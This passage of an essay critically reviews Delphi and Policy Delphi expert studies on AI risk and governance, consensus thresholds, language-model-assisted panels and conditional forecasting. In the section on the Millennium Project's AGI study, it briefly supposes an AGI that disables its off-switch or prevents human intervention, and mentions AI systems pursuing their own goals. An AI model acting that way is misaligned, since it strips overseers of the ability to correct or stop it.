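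Just over a quarter of the experts picked the most popular choice, only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random. The ranking by popularity also differed from the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI was the eighth most common concern but only twentieth by severity. The experts may have worried about risks outside their own field, or about harms that the severity scale captured badly.

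Saeri and colleagues consider the disputes over vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could settle who is exposed to a risk. They consider the disputes over responsibility largely normative, because these depend on how people assign blame along a chain of companies. A regulator who accepted this would commission research on vulnerability and leave the disputes over responsibility to politicians.

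The experts' comments show why responsibility is hard to assign. On discrimination by AI systems, one expert compared a general-purpose model to a knife, arguing that the user should bear more of the blame because knife-makers who took most of it for stabbings would end up making blunt knives. The same expert couldn't see how to hold infrastructure companies responsible without giving up privacy. Another replied, in effect, that these companies decide which models and bias checks their customers can buy, and at what price, so their choices affect everyone downstream.

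These two experts disagree about fairness, but also about how much power cloud companies have, which is a question of fact. The study couldn't separate the two because its definition of responsibility combined obligation (who should act), capability (who can act) and causal influence (whose actions contribute to the harm). Only obligation is clearly a matter of values. Someone who gives a cloud company a 2 may think it has no duty to act, or that it could do nothing useful. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked for a single rating. Three separate ratings would show how much of the dispute is about values, but would make the questionnaire longer.

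### A Delphi study without consensus

*Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-round study that the researchers had hoped would give policymakers a clear set of priorities. They invited 231 experts and received 41, 26 and 43 usable responses in the three rounds. The first round, which opened in October 2019, asked the experts to name ethical problems and possible remedies. In the second, the experts rated the problems and 52 remedies. In the third, each expert picked the three most important remedies for immediate action from the 15 that had scored highest.

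No remedy came close to general support. The most popular, methods for testing AI systems thoroughly, got 16 of the 117 votes, and toolkits for managing AI projects got 13. Those who chose testing disagreed about who should do it, with suggestions including "global experts", "Europe" and "industries". No legislation reached the final 15 remedies, which surprised the researchers because the European Union was preparing an AI law at the time.

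That surprise may come partly from how they made the shortlist. They averaged each remedy's scores for desirability, feasibility and probability, so a law that experts wanted but didn't expect would lose points on both feasibility and probability. The experts rated enforcement of human rights law as more desirable than feasible. They rated high-level expert groups and ethical codes, which already existed, as more probable than desirable, and both reached the shortlist. The result shows that experts in 2020 did not consider legislation both desirable and likely, but they may not have opposed it.

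Stahl and colleagues concluded that "AI" was too broad a term to support shared priorities, and that the problems and remedies were too entangled to rank individually. A simpler explanation for the lack of shared priorities is that their procedure, though well suited to collecting ideas, couldn't have measured convergence. Each round asked a different question, so nobody could reconsider an earlier answer in light of other people's reasons. At least 17 of the people who answered in round three had given no usable answers in round two. The ethics committee also required anonymous data, so the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one round to the next.

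The study also resembles that of Saeri and colleagues more than their conclusions suggest. An even split of 117 votes among 15 remedies would give each about eight, so the top remedy got roughly twice an even share, as did the most common concern in the 2025 study. When AI experts have to choose a few priorities from a long list, their choices vary widely, and three Delphi rounds did not prevent that in either study.

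### Information or conformity

Saeri and colleagues published the panel's final ratings but not how far the ratings had moved since September. Their data are online, so other researchers should be able to calculate this. Comments in the paper's supplement show that some experts did change their ratings. One wrote, "after further reflection, I am changing my rating to highly responsible", reasoning that only governance actors can impose binding standards. Another raised their rating for companies that deploy AI after other experts pointed out that false content spreads at the point of deployment, which is the kind of change the feedback is meant to produce.

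Others kept their ratings. One insisted that every group was highly vulnerable to false information and wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". Another saw that the typical panellist considered users highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, and objected that users suffer the consequences while developers are the ones exposed. These examples show that panellists read the feedback and felt free to reject it, but not how common either response was, because the researchers chose a few comments per risk for their clarity and variety.

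In later rounds, the software also filled in each expert's earlier answers, so experts who did nothing kept them. In the older RAND procedure, the easy option was to move to the middle of the group's answers. Pre-filled answers probably reduce conformity, but they also let busy experts skip the feedback.

Sackman thought conformity was the main effect. After examining about 150 studies and related publications, he described the typical result as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also complained of vague questions, snap judgments and "experts" whose answers often looked no different from laypeople's. He thought the method's accuracy would remain in doubt until researchers compared its results with independently verifiable facts. But his own argument was mostly about method. He said he had suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he didn't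 systematically compare Delphi with other methods.

Experiments have since tested the accuracy of Delphi groups, and *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed them. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than "statistical" groups, which pool people's separate answers. They were less accurate in two studies and tied in two. They were more accurate than groups that talked freely in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two.

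Comparing Delphi groups with pooled answers helps show whether experts revise their answers merely to conform. Suppose five experts forecast 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 serious accidents, and nine happen. If everyone moves halfway to the middle, the forecasts become 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The experts now agree more, but the median is still 6. The median improves only if the people who are furthest off move more than the others. For instance, if the two lowest forecasters read a good argument and both switch to 8, the median rises to 8. Conformity alone would therefore give Delphi groups little advantage over pooled answers, but they usually did better. Some of the movement between rounds must have come from information, or at least from people with weak grounds being more willing to change their answers.

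Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods, so the gains may come from having any sensible structure. They also warned that the typical laboratory version differs from the original method in important ways. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review and the replies to it, adds that the few validation studies often don't report their conditions, which makes it hard to tell what helps accuracy. Experiments on accuracy also need questions with known answers, and nobody can check the panel's forecasts of catastrophe until 2030.

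The same reasoning applies to the RAND panel, whose members became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures over the rounds. Conformity would have drawn their answers together without making the group more pessimistic overall. The members may have found the pessimists' reasons convincing, and they may also have been reacting to the news, because a new US administration took office in January 2025, while the study was running.

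A better test would give half of a panel only the chart and the other half only the comments. If the chart group converged as much as the comments group, that would be good reason to suspect conformity. Saeri and colleagues gave their panel both, as most Delphi researchers would, because leaving out either one deprives some experts of useful information.

### Language models in the process

Someone has to read hundreds of comments between rounds, and researchers have begun to give part of this work to language models. Saeri and colleagues gave panellists AI-generated summaries with the original comments underneath, so panellists could check the summaries themselves. According to the summary of twelve comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals, some experts feared sudden catastrophe and others thought the risk implausible with current systems.

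In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025), working at Google, gave an AI model a larger role. Gemini 2.5 Pro gathered and summarised the published evidence for the panel, and also answered the questions as an additional respondent. A human expert ran the study as facilitator, chose the sources and checked the material. The aim was to let a small panel of senior experts spend its time on judgment.

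They tested the idea in health and exercise, where many published guidelines are available for comparison. They first asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six expert statements on subjects such as insomnia and concussion, using only sources from before the experts met. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions (95%), but elsewhere in the paper the figure is 84% of 32 items. Either result would be impressive, but the six statements appeared between 2012 and 2024, so Gemini may have encountered their conclusions in training, and telling it to use older sources can't remove what it has already learned.

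The second test avoided this by using new answers from people. Six sleep specialists rated 20 statements about insomnia, and Gemini sided with the majority on 19. The exception was a newer class of sleeping drugs, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data and limits on prescribing. Unlike Gemini, the specialists also drew on experience with patients and considered what was practical. This was a 2025 model, and later ones may do better.

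Finally, they used the method to write training advice, with six senior experts on endurance running and six on strength training. The running panel reached consensus on 132 of 143 items. The paper sorts all 159 of the strength panel's items into three categories of consensus, although it also mentions a few that failed to reach consensus. Only 60 of the 159 were "strong" consensus, which required at least 75% of the panel to take the same side for shared reasons. Another 94 were "conditional", meaning the ratings varied but the facilitator judged the reasons compatible. For example, an expert who supports a hard workout for experienced athletes and one who opposes it for beginners would count as agreeing.

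That is often a sensible way to treat such a pair, but it gives the facilitator a lot of power. The same person developed the questions with Gemini's help, classified the reasons and settled the doubtful cases. The experts answered only once, because Speed and Metwally wanted to avoid forcing them to agree. The facilitator could ask them to clarify an answer, but they didn't revise their ratings after seeing everyone else's. By the definition used here, the study was a single-round survey with unusually careful analysis, so it can't show whether an AI summary helps experts change their minds for good reasons.

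AI policy would be a harder test because a model would have less evidence to summarise. Sleeping drugs have been tested in trials, but no country has a long record of licensing AI models. The panel would also have to decide whether to trust a summary written by a model from a company it might want to regulate.

*PSI-Delphi* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) replaces the human panel with synthetic experts to set the relative weights of different concerns when there is no data to derive them from. A synthetic panel is inexpensive and has no dropouts, and it could help find badly worded questions before people see them. But agreement among its members would not be evidence of what human experts think, and the members may share blind spots if they all come from the same model.

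## Policy Delphi studies, which look for disagreement instead of consensus

Murray Turoff designed the Policy Delphi for questions such as whether to require a licence. A panel that forecasts the number of accidents under the licence can get closer to the right answer, because there will eventually be an actual count. But people who accept the same estimate of the licence's effects may still want different things, and the median of their preferences is no closer to any truth than their separate answers. Turoff therefore wanted a study to bring out the options and the assumptions behind them, rather than produce a group answer.

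A policy Delphi produces something different from the severity ratings that Saeri and colleagues collected. Researchers can reuse those ratings, as in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which compares them with what federal policy covers. Turoff meant the results of a policy Delphi for a committee. In his chapter of Linstone and Turoff, he complained that government committees had grown too large to hear everyone, and that junior officials on them wouldn't argue for anything until their supervisors had cleared it. He proposed first drawing out the positions with an anonymous questionnaire to between ten and fifty people, so that a small committee could then work from the results.

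### What changes in the procedure

In the licence example, the researchers state the issue and list the obvious options, which are the thirty-day filing and the drug-style licence. Panellists add any that are missing, so the engineer might propose compulsory insurance. Everyone rates the options, and the researchers ask for reasons wherever panellists disagree. The panel rates those reasons, then rates the options again after seeing how the reasons were rated.

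A full policy Delphi takes about five rounds. Most researchers use three or four by drafting the options themselves and asking for ratings and reasons together in the first round. Turoff thought people with strong views needed at least four rounds. In the second round, they tend to assume that their opponents haven't understood the problem and that a short comment will correct them. They start to write carefully only in the third round, when they see that their opponents still disagree and have arguments of their own.

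The panel should include people on every side of the issue, and Turoff suggested adding a couple of devil's advocates on principle. He also advised researchers to track subgroups to check whether a split follows people's affiliations.

Panellists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and confidence, meaning how sure they are that it is true. The engineer might consider "developers will move abroad" a false argument but an important one, because legislators believe it. Turoff expected options rated desirable but unfeasible, or feasible but undesirable, to prompt a good deal of discussion, which might lead to new options. He left out the neutral answer, so panellists could decline to judge an item but otherwise had to lean one way.

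A policy Delphi does not require answers to converge. Turoff described panels that moved from agreement to disagreement because members discovered that the issue was harder than they had thought, which he regarded as a kind of education.

Researchers have not kept to his procedure. *Advancing the State of Policy Delphi Practice* (de Loë, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 63 Policy Delphi studies from 1971 to 2014 and found little consistency in how researchers designed or ran them. Few tested their results for validity or reliability, and many did not clearly distinguish a Policy Delphi from an ordinary Delphi.

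### European AI governance in 2024

Ojanen and colleagues, at the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, ran what they believe is the first Policy Delphi on AI governance itself. Of the 203 experts they invited, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds between April and June 2024. Nineteen answered the second round, and only 12 of them had also answered the first. Most of the 29 were academics, think tank or NGO staff, or officials of the European Commission and Parliament. Three worked in industry, and only one of those answered the second round.

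The main finding concerns what would keep the AI Act, the European Union's central AI law, useful as the technology changes. In the second round, 18 experts rated six factors from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"):

| Factor | Average |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities to enforce the law | 4.44 |
| Updating the law through secondary legislation | 3.94 |
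| A definition of AI that isn't tied to particular technologies | 3.61 |
| A risk-based approach, with stricter rules for riskier uses | 3.61 |
| Standards developed with industry | 3.56 |
| Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision | 3.39 |

Ojanen and colleagues concluded that experts expect lasting regulation to depend more on enforcement than on the law's scope or technical detail. One respondent wrote, "Regulation will not solve anything on its own." The finding is awkward for the EU, which has relied on technology-neutral wording and increasingly on sandboxes to keep its laws current.

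The panel agreed about enforcement, but not that the other factors matter little. A third of the respondents rated the technology-neutral definition "very important", while two of the 18 rated it "not important at all". It's also easy to call funding for enforcers important when the question doesn't mention its cost or what would be cut to pay for it. Still, the respondents didn't give every factor a 5, though they could have.

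Respondents agreed on other questions too. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. Respondents strongly favoured public investment in digital infrastructure for AI (4.42 on a five-point scale of agreement) and tougher antitrust enforcement against the largest platforms (4.32). They were lukewarm about growing large European AI companies (2.79). One doubted that a European competitor would serve citizens any better, since it would face the same market pressures as an American one.

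The panel split on whether the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly, instead of only how people use AI, with about 58% agreeing and 21% disagreeing. Respondents also divided over whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of the most advanced systems (2.68). One respondent thought safety was too narrow a framework but might be the only one on which countries could cooperate.

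Among the second-round items, opinions varied most on how important a new scientific body for AI governance would be. Some of that disagreement may come from the question's wording, which gave as examples an "Intergovernmental Panel for Climate Change for AI" and a "CERN for AI". The first would review evidence and the second would be a huge shared laboratory, so an expert could easily want one and not the other. Turoff had warned researchers against combining two things in one statement for this reason.

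The written comments also revealed a dispute that did not show up in the ratings. The first panel gave similar answers when asked how serious the risks from AI would be over the next two decades, averaging 3.95 out of 5. But the comments showed that some panelists were worried about harms to society in the near and medium term and others about threats to human survival, so the two groups would presumably want different laws.

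### Wanted but not expected

In the first round, respondents also rated eight statements about the future on two scales from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for desirability.

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance, through treaties or international bodies, exists by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
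| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach stays suitable as AI improves | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Governments severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| EU regulation drives companies and skilled workers elsewhere | 1.86 | 2.64 |
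| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

The experts rated everything they wanted as less likely than desirable, and the two things they didn't want as more likely than desirable. Ojanen and colleagues call this the desirability–probability gap, and citizen participation is one of their main examples.

If the questionnaire had asked only, "Do you support citizen panels on AI?", most of these experts would probably have said yes, and a legislator would have seen strong support without learning that the supporters doubted the panels would happen. Others might have said no because they thought the panels would never be set up, and the legislator would have mistaken their pessimism for opposition. Opponents need a reason to want citizen panels, while pessimists need evidence that officials would set them up and listen to them.

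Averaging the two ratings also hides the gap. Citizen panels would score 3.48 and the lasting suitability of the risk-based approach 3.40, although respondents wanted citizen panels noticeably more and expected them noticeably less. Stahl and colleagues used this kind of average to make their shortlist. Citizens' juries were among the least supported measures in their study, and low expectations may be part of the reason.

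The gap is easy to overstate because a probability rating of 2.82 is close to the middle of the scale. The panel was more unsure about citizen panels than convinced they wouldn't happen. Respondents also put citizen participation last when they ranked five priorities for AI governance. The paper suggests that experts who have to choose prefer technical measures, perhaps because they doubt that participation is feasible. But the average ranks ran only from 2.81 to 3.14, about as close together as in the disinformation survey, so ranking last means very little.

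The ratings also don't show why respondents had doubts. Ojanen and colleagues describe the desirable policies as seeming less probable and less feasible, but these eight items had no feasibility scale. Citizen panels are not hard to organise, but an expert might expect politicians not to bother, or might think AI moves too fast for any panel to keep up. Ojanen and colleagues favour the second explanation. Turoff suggested taking the desirable options and asking how probable each would be if someone took a stated action. If experts rated citizen panels much more probable once the Commission had promised to fund them, the obstacle would be political will, and if their ratings barely changed, it would be something else.

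### New panellists and missing feedback

*The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars* (2023), a Policy Delphi on a different subject, lists four principles for the method: anonymity, statistical summaries, controlled feedback, and repeated collection of answers. Ojanen and colleagues relaxed the last two. Their second questionnaire referred to general findings from the first round, but they did not show panellists the detailed results. They also asked new questions, so nobody rated the same item twice. They admitted seven people who had missed the first round, and ten who had answered it dropped out.

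The researchers defend their design by arguing that a Policy Delphi is meant to bring out many possible policies, not to move people towards a group view. New members added perspectives but had no earlier answers to revise. The first round had also produced too much text to send back in full. The researchers found no systematic differences between the ratings of returning and new respondents, but with groups of twelve and seven, only a very large difference would have been visible.

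This is a reasonable defence of the study as a way to collect options, but a much weaker one of the claim that a consensus "emerged". Turoff dropped the pressure to agree but kept the feedback, because panellists need to see one another's reasons to judge them. This study had no such feedback, so the agreement on enforcement comes from 18 people who each answered once. Conformity did not produce that agreement, which is an advantage over many Delphi studies, but nobody had to face an objection to it either. The study is closer to two small surveys with unusually good comments than to a policy Delphi. The two rounds also had partly different panellists, so the group that wanted citizen participation is not quite the group that put enforcement first.

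Ojanen and colleagues accept that the shortage of industry respondents may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. They think the finding on enforcement is less affected, because companies also want legal certainty. But wanting to know what the law requires doesn't mean companies want a well-funded agency to inspect them. With only one industry respondent in the second round, the researchers could not make the subgroup comparison that Turoff recommended.

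Their measure of consensus is also a problem. Unlike Turoff, they offered a neutral answer, and they counted it together with the neighbouring answers. They report "high" consensus, at 82%, that severe restrictions on larger models were "neutral to unlikely", but half of that 82% had chosen neutral. In total, 46% thought such restrictions unlikely or very unlikely and 9% thought them likely.

### A real-time Delphi on artificial general intelligence

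Turoff expected that the best Policy Delphi would eventually run on a computer, without separate rounds. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, used this format to study how to govern AGI. It did not call the study a Policy Delphi, but it asked participants to assess competing options and published their opposing comments. Its *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) invited everyone studying or working on the subject. From 15 November to 31 December 2023, participants could log in as often as they liked, read the comments and edit their own. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question.

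Participants rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI. The most popular ones concerned human control. Three-quarters gave a 9 or 10 to a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable its off-switch or prevent human intervention, and 74% gave the same ratings to a rule that it must identify itself as AI. Support was lower for measures that would give inspectors more power: 47% for unannounced inspections by third parties, 38% for intercepting chips and electricity going to serious repeat offenders, and 29% for software inside every AGI that continuously audits it.

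The comments give reasons to doubt even some of the popular items. One participant warned that switching off an AGI could be destructive and that attackers might exploit the switch, and suggested shutting down separate modules instead. Sixty percent gave top marks to a requirement to respect Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, but a commenter pointed out that Asimov wrote stories about how badly they work. The executive summary still recommends the three laws to developers, along with a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" that only 29% had rated so highly.

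Participants also rated five models of global governance for effectiveness:

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% | 19% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some tasks left to existing UN and trade bodies | 47% | 25% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips kept in a few centres under international supervision | 42% | 36% |
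| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and for other AI | 41% | 26% |

Concentrating the chips and leaving AGI without an owner are nearly opposite policies, yet they got almost the same share of high ratings. This is hard to interpret because participants rated each policy on a single scale. One participant commented on the decentralised model's probability, writing "This will probably happen anyway", while another commented on its desirability, objecting that nobody would be accountable without an owner. Separate ratings would have shown whether the 45% who rated decentralised AGI highly wanted it, expected it or thought it would work.

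The published report contains only final ratings, so readers can't tell how far opinions moved. A participant who logged in only once, in November, may never have seen the objections others posted in December.

According to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask Jerome Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI, whose members included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The organisation's announcement of *Future AI* (2026), which brings the project together, describes a survey of 335 people. Between 179 and 190 of them rated each governance model, and fewer than half of those who rated a UN agency for AGI expected it to be effective.

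## How much agreement counts as consensus

A panel "reaches consensus" when its answers pass a test the researchers chose, and a different test can reverse the result without anyone changing an answer. *How to reach agreement* (Webbe, Allin and colleagues, 2023) applied nine published consensus rules to the ratings from two finished Delphi studies on which outcomes clinical trials in child health should measure. Under the strictest rule, 5 of the 114 candidate outcomes in the larger study reached consensus, compared with 44 under each of the two most lenient rules.

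### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule counts the share of the panel at one end of the scale, usually the top two or bottom two points. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, which used a Delphi study to develop a reporting guideline for the method, kept an item if at least 75% of respondents chose 6 or 7 out of 7. This rule measures support but doesn't account for how the other respondents answered.

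The interquartile range instead measures how close together the answers are. *Essential Clinical Competencies for Novice Cancer-Ward Nurses Before Independent Practice* required a range below 1, a high average and two other conditions. The range ignores the top and bottom quarters of the answers, so it can miss a sizeable minority. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, compared nine measures by simulating a three-round study with panels of 6 to 50 people. Panel size affected the interquartile range by far the most, but experts' willingness to conform affected it the least.

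A third rule counts the answers within a set distance of the median. It takes every answer into account, but a panel can meet it by agreeing on "neutral".

The last common rule is stability, meaning that answers have stopped changing between rounds. Stability is a good reason to stop asking but poor evidence of agreement, because a panel that splits evenly between ratings of 1 and 5 twice in a row is also stable. *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* combined stability with a measure of support by requiring 75% endorsement in two consecutive ratings. Researchers can use stability only if the same people answer the same question twice, so the studies by Stahl and colleagues and by Ojanen and colleagues could not use it.

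Researchers often don't say which rule they used. In *Defining consensus*, Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) reviewed 100 randomly chosen Delphi studies published from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 set out to measure consensus, but only 72 defined it. Researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus in 86 studies, but they had set a threshold in advance in only 42 of those. Definitions seem to have become more common since. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, a later review of 86 studies in one medical specialty, reports that most defined consensus, though many did not explain when they would stop the survey rounds.

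### Why 75%?

The thresholds also vary. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers have accepted anything from 50% to 97% agreement as consensus. The median threshold is 75%, and Barrios and colleagues found some support for that number in how panels behave.

In five Delphi studies, 628 mental health professionals judged which of 160 to 184 categories were relevant to treating schizophrenia. In the third round, each person saw what percentage had called each category relevant in the second. Categories that had reached 75% usually gained support, and those below 75% usually lost it. The odds of gaining support were about 15 times higher for categories that had reached 75% than for those that hadn't, although 89% of individual ratings didn't change.

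There are two reasons not to treat 75% as a general tipping point. The researchers asked for a list "as short as possible", which gave panelists a reason to drop any category with lukewarm support. They also measured agreement only as the share who answered "relevant", so a category that fell from 30% to 20% counted as losing consensus, even though the panel had moved closer to agreeing that it was irrelevant.

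If 78% of a panel supports a proposal in the second round and the panel is shown that number, support will probably be higher in the third. If the threshold is 80%, that feedback may be enough to produce a "consensus".

### Two rules from studies of AI

Saeri and colleagues consulted the work of Diamond and Barrios when they wrote their consensus rule for ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. According to their methods section, a panel reaches consensus when at least 90% of answers are within one point of the median and more than 60% are on the median itself. They explain that the 90% condition alone would allow consensus among experts who were evenly split across three neighbouring points. The results section and figure captions include only the 90% condition, and a supplementary file gives the second condition as more than 50%. It is unclear which version they used for the published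 results, but anyone could check by recalculating the results from the ratings they put online.

Ojanen and colleagues took their thresholds from an earlier Policy Delphi study. They added the shares of answers on two neighbouring points of the scale, such as 1 and 2, and called the consensus high if the total was above 80%, medium if above 70% and low if above 60%. They used whichever neighbouring pair had the most answers, even if it included the neutral point, so "neutral to unlikely" counted as high consensus.

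Suppose two panels of 20 experts rate the licence from the earlier example, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). In the first panel, 15 experts give a rating of 5 and five give a 1. In the second, three give a 2, 13 give a 3 and four give a 4.

| Rule | 15 fives, 5 ones | 3 twos, 13 threes, 4 fours |
|---|---|---|
| Ojanen and colleagues, counting only one side of the scale | Medium consensus (75%) | None (20%) |
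| Ojanen and colleagues, as they applied it | Medium consensus (75%) | High consensus (85%) |
| Saeri and colleagues, both conditions | None (75% within a point of the median) | Consensus (100% within a point, 65% on it) |
| Interquartile range of 1 or less | Depends on the formula | Consensus (0) |

The first panel passes a test of how many experts support the proposal, while the second passes a test of how close the experts' answers are to each other. A legislator told only that the second panel had reached "consensus on the licence" might assume that its experts support the licence, when only four of the 20 lean towards it.

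The first panel's interquartile range depends on the formula used to calculate quartiles, because exactly a quarter of its answers are 1s. Common formulas give values from 1 to 3. If one of the five opponents switched to 5, every formula would give 0, indicating perfect agreement, although four experts would still be strongly opposed.

### The same answers under both rules

The two rules also give different results on real answers. Ojanen and colleagues published enough detail to reconstruct how many people chose each answer. The table applies both rules to six items on which the researchers reported high consensus.

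| Item, with number of answers | Fullest neighbouring pair | Within a point of the median | On the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments: how likely (22) | 82% | 100% | 45% |
| AI will develop too fast for governments: how desirable (21) | 86% | 100% | 38% |
| Severe restrictions on larger models: how likely (22) | 82% | 91% | 41% |
| Strong global AI governance: how desirable (21) | 86% | 86% | 57% |
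| Resources for enforcing the AI Act: how important (18) | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Continued reliance on industry self-regulation: agreement (20) | 80% | 90% | 45% |

None of the six meets both of the conditions set by Saeri and colleagues. Four meet the 90% condition but have too few answers on the median. The importance of enforcement, the main finding of the European study, meets only the median condition. Two-thirds of the experts gave it the top rating, but three of the 18 rated it neutral or lower, and the 90% condition allows only one.

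The item on self-regulation should not have counted as high even under Ojanen and colleagues' stated rule. The rule requires more than 80%, and the published percentages match 16 answers out of 20, which is exactly 80%. In a panel of 20, each answer is five percentage points, so one answer can change the label.

The labels don't have fixed meanings either. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* uses "strong" for consensus of 95% or more and "moderate" for 61% to 94%. All six of these items would be moderate on that scale.

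### Why extreme ratings look more settled

Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81% of "extremely vulnerable" ratings and 14% of "moderately vulnerable" ones. Experts may agree more about the extreme cases, but the consensus rule would produce some of this gap even if they agreed equally about both.

The condition that a set share of answers match the median is much easier to meet at the ends of the scale. If the median is 5, more than half of the answers must be 5s, so the panel automatically passes the 50% version and needs only slightly more 5s to pass 60%. A median of 3 can occur even when almost nobody answers 3. For example, the median is 3 if ten experts answer 2, one answers 3 and ten answer 4.

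The 90% condition seems to work the other way, because only ratings of 4 and 5 are within a point of 5, while 2, 3 and 4 are all within a point of 3. This makes the condition harder to meet for a panel whose median is only just 5. In the table above, the two items that fail it are also the only two with a median of 5. But the scale stops at 5, so no rating can be too high to count.

Suppose that 20 experts' opinions are spread in the same way on two questions: eight hold the central view, four are one step above it, four are one step below, two are two steps above and two are two steps below. If the central view is 3, the panel gives two 1s, four 2s, eight 3s, four 4s and two 5s. It fails both conditions, because only 80% of the answers are within a point of the median and 40% are on it. If the central view is 5, the six experts who would have gone higher have to answer 5 as well. The panel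 then gives fourteen 5s, four 4s and two 3s, and it passes both conditions, with 90% of the answers within a point of the median and 70% on it. The rule used by Ojanen and colleagues has the same bias, since it would find no consensus in the first case (60% in the fullest pair) and high consensus in the second (90%).

Strong disagreement also tends to produce a middling median. If half of a panel answers 1 and half answers 5, the median is 3, although nobody thinks the group is moderately vulnerable. A panel split evenly between low and high ratings can never have a median of 5. Some groups may therefore be rated "moderate" because experts disagreed about them, rather than because their exposure is moderate.

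The meaning of the 14% also depends on which version of the rule the researchers applied. If they used only the 90% condition, more than a tenth of the experts answered "not at all vulnerable" or "extremely vulnerable" in each of the remaining 86% of moderate cases, which would be a serious dispute. If they used both conditions, many of these cases may have failed only because experts were divided among 2, 3 and 4, a division that a regulator could reasonably ignore.

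### What to publish

Researchers should fix the rule for consensus before they see any answers, because Webbe and colleagues' results suggest that they could otherwise find a rule to fit almost any conclusion. The CREDES checklist for Delphi studies, which appears in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, includes setting a threshold in advance and planning what to do if the panel misses it. It exempts exploratory studies, which could include most Policy Delphi studies, but researchers who use the exemption should avoid calling their results consensus. The rule also needs to cover details such as whether "neutral" answers count towards a side and whether "don't know" answers count in the total.

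They should also publish how many people chose each answer, so that readers can apply a different rule, as the table above does. Saeri and colleagues reported average distributions for their severity estimates and set no consensus threshold. They thought a threshold would be inappropriate there because each answer was a set of percentages.

Finally, researchers should report the results under a second rule that measures something different from the first. A study that uses closeness to the median could add a measure of support. *Important Health Care Components to Promote Sexual and Reproductive Health* combines the two by requiring at least half of the panel to give the same answer and at least 80% to lean the same way. Both of the invented panels would fail this rule. Of the six European items, only global governance and enforcement resources would pass, and these are the two that fail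 the 90% condition. Publishing both results on enforcement resources would let a legislator see that most of the experts considered them very important and that three of the 18 were unconvinced.

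## Forecasts under stated conditions, and what they show about policy disputes

A consensus rule measures how far apart a panel's answers are, but a legislator also needs to know the reasons behind them. Suppose three economists all oppose paying every adult a basic income to protect people who lose work to AI. The first doubts that AI will be able to do most jobs soon. The second expects very capable AI but thinks firms will adopt it slowly. The third expects heavy job losses but would rather spend the money on retraining. A survey would record unanimous opposition, though only the third economist would still oppose the policy if unemployment rose sharply. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) points out that debates about AI and the economy often merge three questions: what AI will be able to do, what would happen to the economy if it could, and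 which policies would then be best.

Conditional forecasts separate how likely an expert thinks a possible future is from what the expert expects if it happens. Researchers describe a few such futures, or scenarios. Each expert gives the probability of each scenario and a forecast that assumes it happens. The expert's overall forecast should equal the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities.

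Take two invented economists who both expect the economy to grow by 2% a year without rapid AI progress. A gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 3% growth if it comes. B gives it a 30% chance and expects 9%. Their overall forecasts are:

A: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

B: 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1

An ordinary survey would record only the two growth forecasts, 2.2% and 4.1%, and not why they differ by 1.9 points. If both economists gave rapid progress a 25% probability but kept their own growth figures, their forecasts would be 2.25% and 3.75%, still 1.5 points apart. If they instead kept their own probabilities but both expected 6% growth under rapid progress, their forecasts would be 2.8% and 3.2%, only 0.4 points apart. Most of their dispute is therefore about what rapid progress would do to the economy, rather than how likely it is.

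### A panel that answers repeatedly

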